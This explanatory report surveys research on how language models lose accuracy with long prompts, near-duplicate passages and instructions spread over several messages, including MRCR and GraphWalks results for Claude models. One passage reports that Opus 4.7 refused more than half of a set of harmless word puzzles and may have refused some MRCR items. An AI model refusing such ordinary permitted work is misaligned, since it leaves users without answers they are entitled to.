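Newer models may also reason less when the prompt contains a lot of other text. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. Each problem was complete and came at the end of the prompt, so the models had nothing to search for.

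| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after the plays (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after the plays |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

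Much of the reasoning that models left out on longer inputs was checking. Qwen3-32B did 12 percent less reasoning up to its first possible answer and 36 percent less after it. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens from pieces of its reasoning and had it write 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning within those new tokens in 21 percent of cases without filler and 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of filler.

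When the researchers told Gemma 4 to check everything again, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8 percent without them. Rechecking evidently helps less in a long prompt. The researchers also trained a small model on prompts with filler. It went back to reasoning at almost its normal length, but its accuracy on easier problems still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent when irrelevant text came before them. Shorter reasoning is therefore probably only part of the cause of the lower accuracy.

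### Experiments in which extra text did little harm

*MUDDLE* seems to contradict these results for one model, but the pattern is less clear for others. It uses 270 questions, each about one source document, and adds either random documents or documents on the same topic. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3 percent correctly with the source alone, 74.8 percent with four random documents added (a difference of four questions), and 70.7 percent with four on-topic documents. Grok 4.3 fell from 74.4 percent to 70.7 with random documents and 68.2 with on-topic ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four on-topic documents than with four random ones. The prompts with on-topic documents were also 6 to 11 percent longer than those with random documents, so the lengths did not match exactly.

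But the source documents were already long. The median prompt with no added documents had 116,000 characters, or about 29,000 tokens at Google's conversion rate, and adding four random documents brought it to about 91,000 tokens. The baseline prompts in *MUDDLE* are therefore about as long as the longest prompts Du and colleagues tested. If GPT-5 mini loses accuracy over the first 29,000 tokens, the baseline score already includes that loss.

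Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested much shorter texts in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put irrelevant text before a phrase such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score the model gave the correct next word. Even a short sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin". The effect levelled off at about 50 tokens, but the longest text in this test had only 300 tokens, while the shortest filler Du and colleagues used had 3,750.

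The levelling off also doesn't mean that accuracy stops falling, because a lower score for the right word doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Kukreja and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68 percent correctly with only those paragraphs, 44 percent with four irrelevant ones added and 18 percent with eight. Accuracy with eight rose to 47 percent when the researchers blocked about ten attention heads from reading the context as the model produced its answer. The prompt was as long as before, so these few heads accounted for more than half of the loss.

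*Distractor-Aware Truncation* instead shortened BABILong's prompts to a quarter of their length while keeping every relevant fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 32.5 to 42.9 percent, a somewhat larger gain than Claude Haiku's. GPT-5.5 rose only from 93.3 to 95.0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 72.5 to 73.3. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, but Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so the irrelevant text probably wasn't what limited its accuracy.

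Cutting the middle of the prompt without checking its content sharply lowered scores, to 30.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Fewer than 1 percent of the shortened prompts still contained all the relevant facts. In a test on networks of linked items, with a median length of 68,000 tokens, removing three quarters of the text but keeping every relevant link did not significantly change the scores of any of the four models.

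Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) added several kinds of irrelevant padding to questions about spelling. Length was not a general problem, but a few models were sensitive to the kind of padding, and one did much worse when the padding was English text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested logical proofs. When the prompt contained only the statements a proof needed, longer proofs required longer prompts, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of proof length from that of prompt length. They then varied the number of steps while keeping the text the same length. More steps and longer text each lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

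These findings mostly don't conflict, because the studies used different lengths, tasks and models. The large losses in the 2025 experiment came from small models within the first 30,000 tokens, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost far less on the same problems padded with whitespace. Settling how much length matters now would require testing one current model on the same problems with 50, 30,000 and 90,000 tokens of the same filler.

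### Copying the evidence into a new prompt

A model that can copy facts from a long prompt but can't use them well there may do better if those facts are first copied into a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this with two calls to the model. In the first, the model receives the whole text and copies out the relevant passages. In the second, it receives only those passages and the question.

This raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. It also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without filler, so a few points of the gain may be unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained less on RULER, a standard long-context test. On one set of questions it gained 0 to 2.6 points, with no gain at the longest length, 128,000 tokens. On a harder set it gained 2 to 4 points, with the largest gain at 32,000 tokens.

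The method depends on the model copying the right passages. The small open models often failed to do this on RULER and scored lower than when they answered directly. The paper omits those figures. The first call also has to process the entire long prompt, so the method uses more compute than answering directly.

In the refund task, the agent could copy every rule about refunds from its history into a new prompt, add only the code, and review it there. The approval rule would then be close to the code and easy to find, unless the agent overlooked it while copying, in which case the reviewing model would not see it at all.

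## Two Claude models and the tests of million-token prompts

Du and colleagues tested prompts of up to 30,000 tokens, about 3 percent of the window that leading models now have. For much longer prompts, developers publish their own scores. In 2026 Anthropic relied on two tests, MRCR v2 and GraphWalks. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on MRCR v2 but better on GraphWalks. Users and an Anthropic employee then disagreed about whether the new model had become worse at using long prompts.

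### Copying one of eight replies

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed the task in 2024, and developers now mostly use a version that OpenAI published and corrected in December 2025. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the fourth poem about a certain subject.

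In a small example of a test item, a user asks three times for a line about tapirs, with other requests in between. The replies are "Tapirs sleep at noon", "Tapirs swim at dusk" and "Tapirs graze at dawn". The final message asks the model to repeat the second line about tapirs and put the code x7Q in front of it.

If the code is missing, the answer scores zero. Otherwise the scoring program removes the code and compares the answer with the right reply:

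match ratio = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the matching stretches, and T is the number of characters in both texts together. A perfect copy scores 1. A model that gives the first line instead of the second still scores 0.62, because the lines share "Tapirs s" and " at ", which are 12 characters in each line, out of 39 in the two lines together. Real replies are longer and have less in common, so a wrong one scores lower, but usually above 0. An average of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean the model picked the right reply 60 percent of the time.

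The hardest version has eight identical requests. The model must copy the reply to one of them, and it can distinguish that reply from the seven distractors only by their order in the conversation.

### Following links through a list

GraphWalks, which OpenAI also published, fills the prompt with a list of one-way links between nodes. The nodes have random names made of digits and letters. A miniature list could be:

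a3 → 7f, a3 → c1, 7f → 0e, c1 → 0e, c1 → 9b, d4 → 9b

One kind of question asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. The parents of 9b are c1 and d4. The other kind requires a breadth-first search, for example to find all nodes exactly two links away from a3. The first step leads to 7f and c1, and the second leads to the answer, 0e and 9b. A model can find parents by looking through the whole list for one name. In a breadth-first search, each step depends on the one before, so a model that misses a link early can also miss every node beyond it.

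The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers 0e, 9b and 7f has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8.

Anthropic changed the test, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original program. In the original wording, a model could take "depth 2" to include nodes one link away, so Anthropic's version asks for nodes at exactly that depth. The original program also gave zero whenever the right answer was "none", even if the model answered correctly. Anthropic found many such items and gives full marks for an empty answer to them. This is fairer, but a model that searches badly and finds nothing also gets full marks.

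### Opus 4.6 and its two sets of scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, reports two scores for the model on each long-context test. For one, the model could use up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning. For the other, it decided how much to reason, with its effort setting at the maximum. Each Opus 4.6 score is an average over five trials. The table compares them with the scores of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the 64,000-token limit. All MRCR scores are for prompts containing eight identical requests.

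| Test and prompt length in tokens | Opus 4.6, 64,000-token allowance | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MRCR, 128,000 to 256,000 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 10.8 |
| MRCR, 524,000 to 1,024,000 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 18.5 |
| GraphWalks search, 256,000 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 44.9 |
| GraphWalks search, half 256,000 and half 1,024,000 | 41.2 | 38.7 | 25.6 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256,000 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 81.0 |
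| GraphWalks parents, half 256,000 and half 1,024,000 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 50.2 |

Articles give different MRCR scores for the model at a million tokens because they take them from different columns of the results table. Research & Development World reports 76 percent, the result at maximum effort, while others give 78.3. Some of the longest prompts exceeded the million-token limit for customers, so Anthropic ran them with an internal setting. On the prompts that fit the limit, the score was within one point of the published one.

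The usual labels also don't show how long the prompts were. "MRCR at 1M" includes prompts of little more than half a million tokens. "GraphWalks 1M" is an even mix of 100 problems with 256,000 tokens and 100 with 1,024,000. If the published score is a plain average, the score on the longer half is twice the published score minus the score on the shorter half. For the search questions, that is 2 × 41.2 − 61.5, or about 21 percent. So a model that scored 78.3 on MRCR's longest range of prompts scored only about 21 on a graph search at a similar length.

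Sonnet 4.5's score of 10.8 is lower than a random choice would produce. A model that copied one of the eight replies at random would be exactly right 12.5 percent of the time and would also earn some partial credit. Sonnet 4.5 must often have failed in some way other than copying the wrong reply, perhaps by leaving out the code or declining to answer. It also did better on the longer prompts, which would be odd if finding the reply were its only difficulty.

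No other developer's model in the card came close to Opus 4.6 on MRCR. Context Arena, a site that tests models independently, measured 58.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, 45.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 63.9 for GPT-5.2 in the shorter range. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.0, six points higher than Context Arena's. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, ranks Claude, GPT and Gemini models using scores from several such testers. Differences between testers could account for a five-point lead, but not for one of more than 20 points.

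### The drop in April

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. The technology site allthings.how compared the scores in its system card with those in Opus 4.6's, and Zvi Mowshowitz added the GraphWalks results in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). The table combines the main figures. For MRCR and GraphWalks, it uses Opus 4.6's scores with the 64,000-token allowance.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
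| MRCR, 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR, 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |
| GraphWalks search, both lengths | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (research in several steps) | 91.3 | 89.1 |

On MRCR, Opus 4.7 scored 33 points lower than Opus 4.6 in the shorter range and 46 points lower in the longer one. Its score also fell more with length, dropping 27 points from the shorter range to the longer, compared with about 14 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's scores were almost the same as those of Gemini 3 Flash, which had 58.5 in the shorter range and 32.6 in the longer.

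The GraphWalks search score rose by 17 points. Mowshowitz labels it "256K-1M", which fits the mixed set of problems. The score for parents also rose, but by less. Because of a misprint, the new parents score could be either 75.1 or 76.5, but both are higher than either of Opus 4.6's scores.

Users on Hacker News quickly noticed the MRCR figures. One wrote that Anthropic had traded retrieval in long prompts for better software engineering and mathematics, and another planned to handle long prompts differently. A third wondered whether the million-token window cost too much to run and whether Anthropic had stopped aiming for it.

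### Whether MRCR asks for the wrong thing

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, defended the new model by arguing that MRCR is built around "stacking distractors to trick the model" and that people don't use long prompts this way. Cherny added that Anthropic cares more about applied work than about retrieving needles. The company had kept MRCR in the Opus 4.7 card "for scientific honesty" while phasing it out. Cherny called GraphWalks a better signal and said that the model did very well on long-context code in internal tests, but gave no figures.

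The timing partly supports Cherny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, nine days before Opus 4.7, and already listed GraphWalks as its long-context test and left MRCR out. But Anthropic may have known Opus 4.7's results by then, so it may still have dropped MRCR because the model did badly. Two months before Opus 4.7, it had presented Opus 4.6's MRCR result as the best available in "long context comprehension".

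The criticism is partly right, because people seldom need the fourth of eight poems word for word. But near-duplicates are common in an agent's history. An agent that edits a file eight times may have eight versions of it in its context window, along with several test reports that differ in one line. It usually needs the latest version, which is easier to identify than the fourth, but confusing two versions can still ruin the work.

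GraphWalks isn't much closer to ordinary use. People rarely ask a model to trace random names through a million tokens, and the links in the list all look alike. It is easier than MRCR in one respect, because the names are distinct and the model can find the right line by exact match. In MRCR the requests are identical, so the model has to keep track of their order.

That difference explains the split result fairly well. Opus 4.7 seems to have become worse at telling apart passages that fit the same description, or at least less likely to do so carefully. It probably did not become worse at reaching text far back in the prompt, since it would then have had trouble with GraphWalks too.

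### Whether the new model reasoned less

Mowshowitz offers another explanation, that Opus 4.6 did well on MRCR by using a very large reasoning allowance, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. The newer model always adjusts how much it reasons automatically, although users can still change its effort.

Opus 4.6's scores are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. It scored 91.9 and 78.3 with the fixed allowance, and 93.0 and 76.0 when it chose how much to reason at maximum effort, so removing the allowance made little difference for that model. It could still have mattered for Opus 4.7 if that model reasons much less when given the same choice.

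There are signs that it sometimes does. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked Opus 4.7 to name the author of 1,000 unpublished words that Piper had written. With maximum reasoning, it was right all five times. In the ordinary chat app, it was unreliable and sometimes succeeded only after Piper pushed it to think more. Rodionov and colleagues had found that several other models also reason less when a prompt contains a lot of unrelated text.

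If too little reasoning were the whole explanation, though, the graph search should have suffered too, because it needs step-by-step work. A model might reason at length for a search but only briefly when copying a poem, and then make mistakes with the poem. Comparing the number of reasoning tokens each model used on each test would show whether this happened.

Opus 4.7 may also have refused some of the MRCR items. Lech Mazur, who runs a set of independent tests, reported that it refused more than half of a set of word puzzles. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for Opus 4.6, so refusals caused most of the drop in its score, but not all. An MRCR prompt can look just as pointless as a word puzzle. A refusal without the code scores zero, as does a failure to find the reply, and the average doesn't separate the two.

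### Reports from long documents and long sessions

Users' experience with Opus 4.7 was mixed, and little of it came from prompts as long as those in the tests. Mowshowitz quotes a programmer who had worked at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without the model losing track, and who found it much better than Opus 4.6 for long coding sessions. Another user shows every new model an unpublished story full of characters who lie to each other, and Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently. The story is 160 kilobytes, or about 40,000 tokens, which is less than a third of the length of the shortest MRCR prompt in the comparison. This user's result therefore doesn't conflict with the MRCR results.

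A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the lower score gave a more accurate picture of Opus 4.6, which in the commenter's experience became forgetful in long sessions. Opus 4.6's score of 91.9 on MRCR was genuine. If the model was still forgetful in practice, MRCR is a poor guide to such forgetfulness, which is close to what Cherny argued.

Scores on the two web-research tests fell slightly, by 4.4 and 2.2 points, but at least one of these tests is a poor measure of how well a model handles long prompts. When Anthropic ran BrowseComp with Opus 4.6, software summarised the history whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, so the model could use up to 10 million tokens in total without having a very long prompt. If Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 the same way, something other than prompt length must have caused the decline on BrowseComp.

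On the evidence so far, the loss on MRCR was real and far too large to come from the choice of settings. It was probably also narrow, though the best published evidence for that is still a synthetic puzzle, because the applied results are either anecdotes or internal tests without numbers.

### Scores after Opus 4.7

Anthropic's May 28 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists GraphWalks as its only long-context test. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its evaluations, but those no longer include MRCR, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 4.8 has regained the lost skill.

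GraphWalks scores have kept rising. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's card, as reported by agentpedia.codes, a site about coding models. According to jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 ran at maximum effort over five trials. The table shows scores on the search questions, where Opus 4.6 also ran at maximum effort.

| Model | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 and 1,024,000 tokens |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
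| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

If the second column is still an even mix of the two lengths, Mythos 5 scored about 68 on the longest problems alone, and Opus 4.6 scored 16 at this setting. That is a large improvement within a few months, but Mythos 5 still scores more than 20 points lower when the list grows from a quarter of a million tokens to a million.

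Comparable figures for the newest models are harder to find. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of test results that includes GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The tests cover coding, business tasks, robotics and other areas, but not long prompts. The last GPT score that Mowshowitz gives on MRCR is GPT-5.4's 79.3 in the shorter range, well above Opus 4.7's. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy also declines as the prompt approaches a million tokens.

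When Opus 4.7 was released, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis rated it level with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall. OpenAI led on AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis's own test of reasoning over long documents.

### From a test score to a long task

A high MRCR score shows that a model can find a passage by its description and its order among similar passages, even hundreds of thousands of tokens back, and copy it accurately. A high GraphWalks search score shows that it can do many exact lookups, each depending on the last. Both abilities are useful to an agent, and a low score on either is a reason to keep old drafts and outdated documents out of its prompt.

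Neither test checks whether a model notices that it needs a fact. The last message in an MRCR prompt specifies which reply to fetch, and a GraphWalks question gives the starting node. In the refund task, nobody tells the agent to look for the approval rule, so a model could trace every link in a million-token list and still overlook the rule during the review.

Results on long tasks don't follow MRCR closely either. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, making thousands of decisions, and is scored by its final bank balance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971, nearly the same, although Opus 4.7 scored much lower on MRCR. At a higher effort setting, Opus 4.7 reached $10,937. The simulation manages the model's history, so the model doesn't depend on finding information in an ever-growing prompt.

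Developers' claims about very long tasks often involve similar help. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" and improving its results with its own notes. A task of several million tokens can't fit in a one-million-token window, so success depends on the notes and the surrounding software as well as how well the model reads a long prompt.

Both tests also give the model a finished text. Another model wrote the replies in an MRCR conversation, and the list in GraphWalks contains no mistakes. In real work, the model itself has written much of a long prompt, including guesses it made before it had all the information.

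## The same task given at once or over several messages

In a conversation, a model often guesses before it has all the facts. For example, someone asks for a program, the model writes one, and the person then mentions a requirement that would have changed it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance by giving models the same tasks in a single message and spread over several. The study, first released in May 2025, tested 15 models of that time, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

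### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The researchers took complete instructions from existing tests and used a language model to split each one into short pieces, which they call shards. The first shard gives the goal. Each of the others adds one fact, and these can come in any order. Two of the researchers reviewed every set of shards by hand.

One instruction is a school mathematics problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take Jay to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is 5 hours. The five pieces are the question of when Jay will be ready, the planned snowball fight with Jay's sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The table shows how the model received the problem in each condition.

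| Condition | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Whole | The original problem in one message |
| List | All five pieces as bullet points in one message |
| Piece by piece | The question first, then one more piece in each message |
| Repetition | The same, but each message also repeats all earlier pieces |
| Recap | Piece by piece, then a last message that lists everything again |

In the piece-by-piece condition, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It received all the pieces and the conversation so far, picked the piece that fitted best, and reworded it casually. Nobody told the tested model that more facts were coming, but if it asked about a missing one, the simulated user could supply it.

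Suppose the fact about melting comes in the last message. After the first four messages, a model might divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours. Once the last message mentions the melting, the model can start again and get 5 hours, or it can adjust its earlier answer. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This total is wrong because it leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

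The scoring favoured the conversations. A program checked every full answer, the conversation ended as soon as one was right, and the best answer set the score. In the snowball problem, a model could have up to five tries in a conversation, compared with one when it received everything at once.

### Scores on six tasks

The six tasks were writing a Python function, writing a database query, calling software functions ("actions"), solving a mathematics problem, captioning a table, and writing a summary, with citations, of about 20 documents. Each task had about 100 instructions, and each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the models. Captions and summaries have stricter scales, so even good ones score low.

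| Task | GPT-4o, whole | GPT-4o, list | GPT-4o, piece by piece | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole | Gemini 2.5 Pro, list | Gemini 2.5 Pro, piece by piece |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Python | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Actions | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
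| Captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, scores were 39 percent lower when the instruction was given piece by piece than when it was given all at once. This is a relative loss, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. Every score fell except that of Cohere's Command-A on the caption task, which rose by 0.2 points, although the paper says that every model did worse on every task. Stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

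When given the list, models kept about 95 percent of their score on the whole instruction, so the rewording did little harm. This is partly because the researchers had discarded any instruction on which models using the list scored below 80 percent of their original score in a trial run. Even so, the later loss can't come from facts lost when the instruction was split.

### Lost ability and lost consistency

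Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the score of a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude and unreliability are calculated for each instruction and then averaged. When the task was given piece by piece, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average and unreliability rose by 112 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on a good run fell from 83 to 71 points, and the score on a bad run fell from 70 to 20.

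The paper's conclusion that models mostly lose consistency rather than ability depends heavily on how it defines the two. On four of the tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, and an instruction that a model solves in anything from two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to three therefore still has an aptitude of 100. The results show that models can still solve most of these problems some of the time, which is a good reason to try again, but not that their ability is nearly intact.

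### Answering too early and keeping the answer

In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models usually answered right after the first message, so early and late answers couldn't be compared.

This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and some problems may be more likely to lead to early guesses. *Found in Conversation* (2026) provides better evidence. It trained models to wait for the last message before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on tasks given piece by piece rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. Waiting may not account for the whole gain, because the training also targeted the final answer, using the model's own answers to the full instructions as a guide.

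An early answer causes later errors when the model keeps building on it. In an example from Laban and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the calories in someone's pastries. The first message didn't say what the pastries were, so the model invented four kinds, including a chocolate croissant. When the user mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model added them to its list as a fifth kind. It correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for 300 mini muffins, but gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of 85,000.

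Even correct answers were longer when the model received the instruction over several messages. Correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received the whole instruction at once, and correct database queries were 14 percent longer. The models had probably kept code they wrote for guesses the user never confirmed.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the same conclusion inside the network. In *Geometry of Divergence*, they ran the same programming and mathematics tasks on open models and recorded the internal state at the end of each user message. These states covered a narrower range in failed conversations, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the model had settled on an approach too soon.

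Models also neglected facts from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each message added two documents, and the model updated its summary each time. After eight messages, 20 percent of its citations were to documents from the last message and 13 percent to those from the first, but only 8 percent each to those from the second and third. This resembles a lopsided version of the U-shaped curve. An even split would be 12.5 percent per message, so the first message's documents got about an even share, and the main pattern is a preference for recent documents. The effect was weaker in the better models.

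Long replies are the fourth cause the paper names. On five of the six tasks, models scored lower in the conversations where they wrote more, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions. Replies from the reasoning models were about a third longer than those from the other models, which may be why the extra reasoning didn't help.

### Recap, repetition and lower temperature

If models fail because the facts are scattered, gathering them should help. The researchers tested this with two models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The table gives the average scores.

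| Model | Whole | List | Piece by piece | Repetition | Recap |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repeating all earlier facts in each message recovered 18 percent of GPT-4o's loss and 31 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. The paper's text gives a range of 15 to 20 percent, which fits only GPT-4o. Recapping the facts in the last message recovered about half of the loss, although that message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. A recap is also harder to use, because users rarely know which message will be the last.

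The recap and the list each give the model nearly the same facts in one message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when that message opened the conversation and 76.6 when it came at the end, so the earlier messages lowered the score by about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues saw an almost complete recovery when they repeated a problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt. But their filler was other problems, whereas here it was the model's own failed attempts at the same problem, which are probably more harmful as distractors.

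The researchers also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be nearly identical. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, lowering the temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instruction came piece by piece, unreliability was still about 30 for both models, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a token, and in a conversation, one token changed early affects every later message.

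Telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask questions, raised its average score only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score on Python tasks rose by almost 7 points, but its score on actions fell by 6.

### Models from GPT-5 onward

When Laban's team later repeated the test with newer models, the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10 to 20 percent. Laban expects larger losses with real users, who may change their minds partway through.

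The figures are hard to check. The Decoder credits a post on X, and Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* project page still gives the 39 percent. The two numbers may also have different baselines, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the list, while the original 39 percent is relative to the whole instruction. The original loss was about 36 percent when measured against the list, so the real improvement could be as small as three points. In the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already lost only 16 percent on Python.

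Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They found that the trouble models had finding facts in the middle of long contexts has largely disappeared. Models struggle less than before with multi-turn instructions, but they still struggle. If this also holds for the kind of conversation Laban and colleagues studied, facts given in later messages are now a more persistent problem than facts in the middle of a long prompt.

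### When splitting a task does harm

Prompt length can explain very little of this. All the conversations stayed under 20,000 tokens, and outside the summary task most stayed under 8,000. GPT-4o lost 26 points on the mathematics problems, compared with 7 when Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of blank space to problems from the same collection.

The number of messages doesn't by itself cause the problem either. Laban and colleagues also tested translation, giving the models two more sentences of a German text in each message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole text at once. The models can translate new sentences without changing the earlier translation, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the entire answer. Models therefore seem to do worse when they commit to an answer that later information overturns, and that answer stays in the prompt.

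This happens even with two messages. In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. Going from one message to two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. The researchers say finer cutting makes no major difference, but GPT-4o's unreliability reached 71 with eight pieces. GPT-4o-mini's levelled off sooner; it was 45 with two pieces and 56 with eight.

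The effect of staged prompting depends heavily on what each stage leaves out. Asking an agent to read, then plan, then write code does not have to cause harm if the agent has every requirement before it plans, but revealing the requirements in stages is risky. Suppose the shop's owner asks for refunds, lets the agent write the code, and only then mentions that a second employee must approve large ones. The agent's history now contains a finished design with no approval step, and the agent is likely to add a check to that design even though the records and the order of operations also need to change.

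Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation at that point, with all the requirements in one message. The scores for the list support this. They also suggest asking the model to write the list, but they didn't test this. A model that missed facts in the middle of a conversation may also leave them out of the list, so the owner should compare it with the original messages before using it.

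It is less certain how often this happens to real users. The simulated user gave out one fact at a time and seldom objected to a wrong answer, whereas a person might well say immediately that the pastries were not croissants. Laban and colleagues think their test understates the problem, because the simulated user had always given all the facts by the end of the conversation and a real user may not. An agent working alone has no one to correct it. It can commit to an answer too early in the same way, after an incomplete reading of its own files, and then build on that answer over many more steps.

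## Agents on long tasks and whether steps or length cause failure

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work, so even rare mistakes matter. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

P(n) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The longest task it can complete with probability s is n = ln s / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy per step. It therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. A gain in accuracy that is barely visible on a short test can let the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

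Neither assumption holds for real agents. They can repair mistakes, and an agent that is 99 percent accurate at each step does as well as one that is 99.9 percent accurate if it fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm. The steps also aren't equally hard, because each one adds text to the history. If accuracy falls evenly from 99.9 percent at the first step to 97.9 percent at the hundredth, the chance of success is 33 percent, compared with 90 percent if accuracy stays at 99.9 percent.

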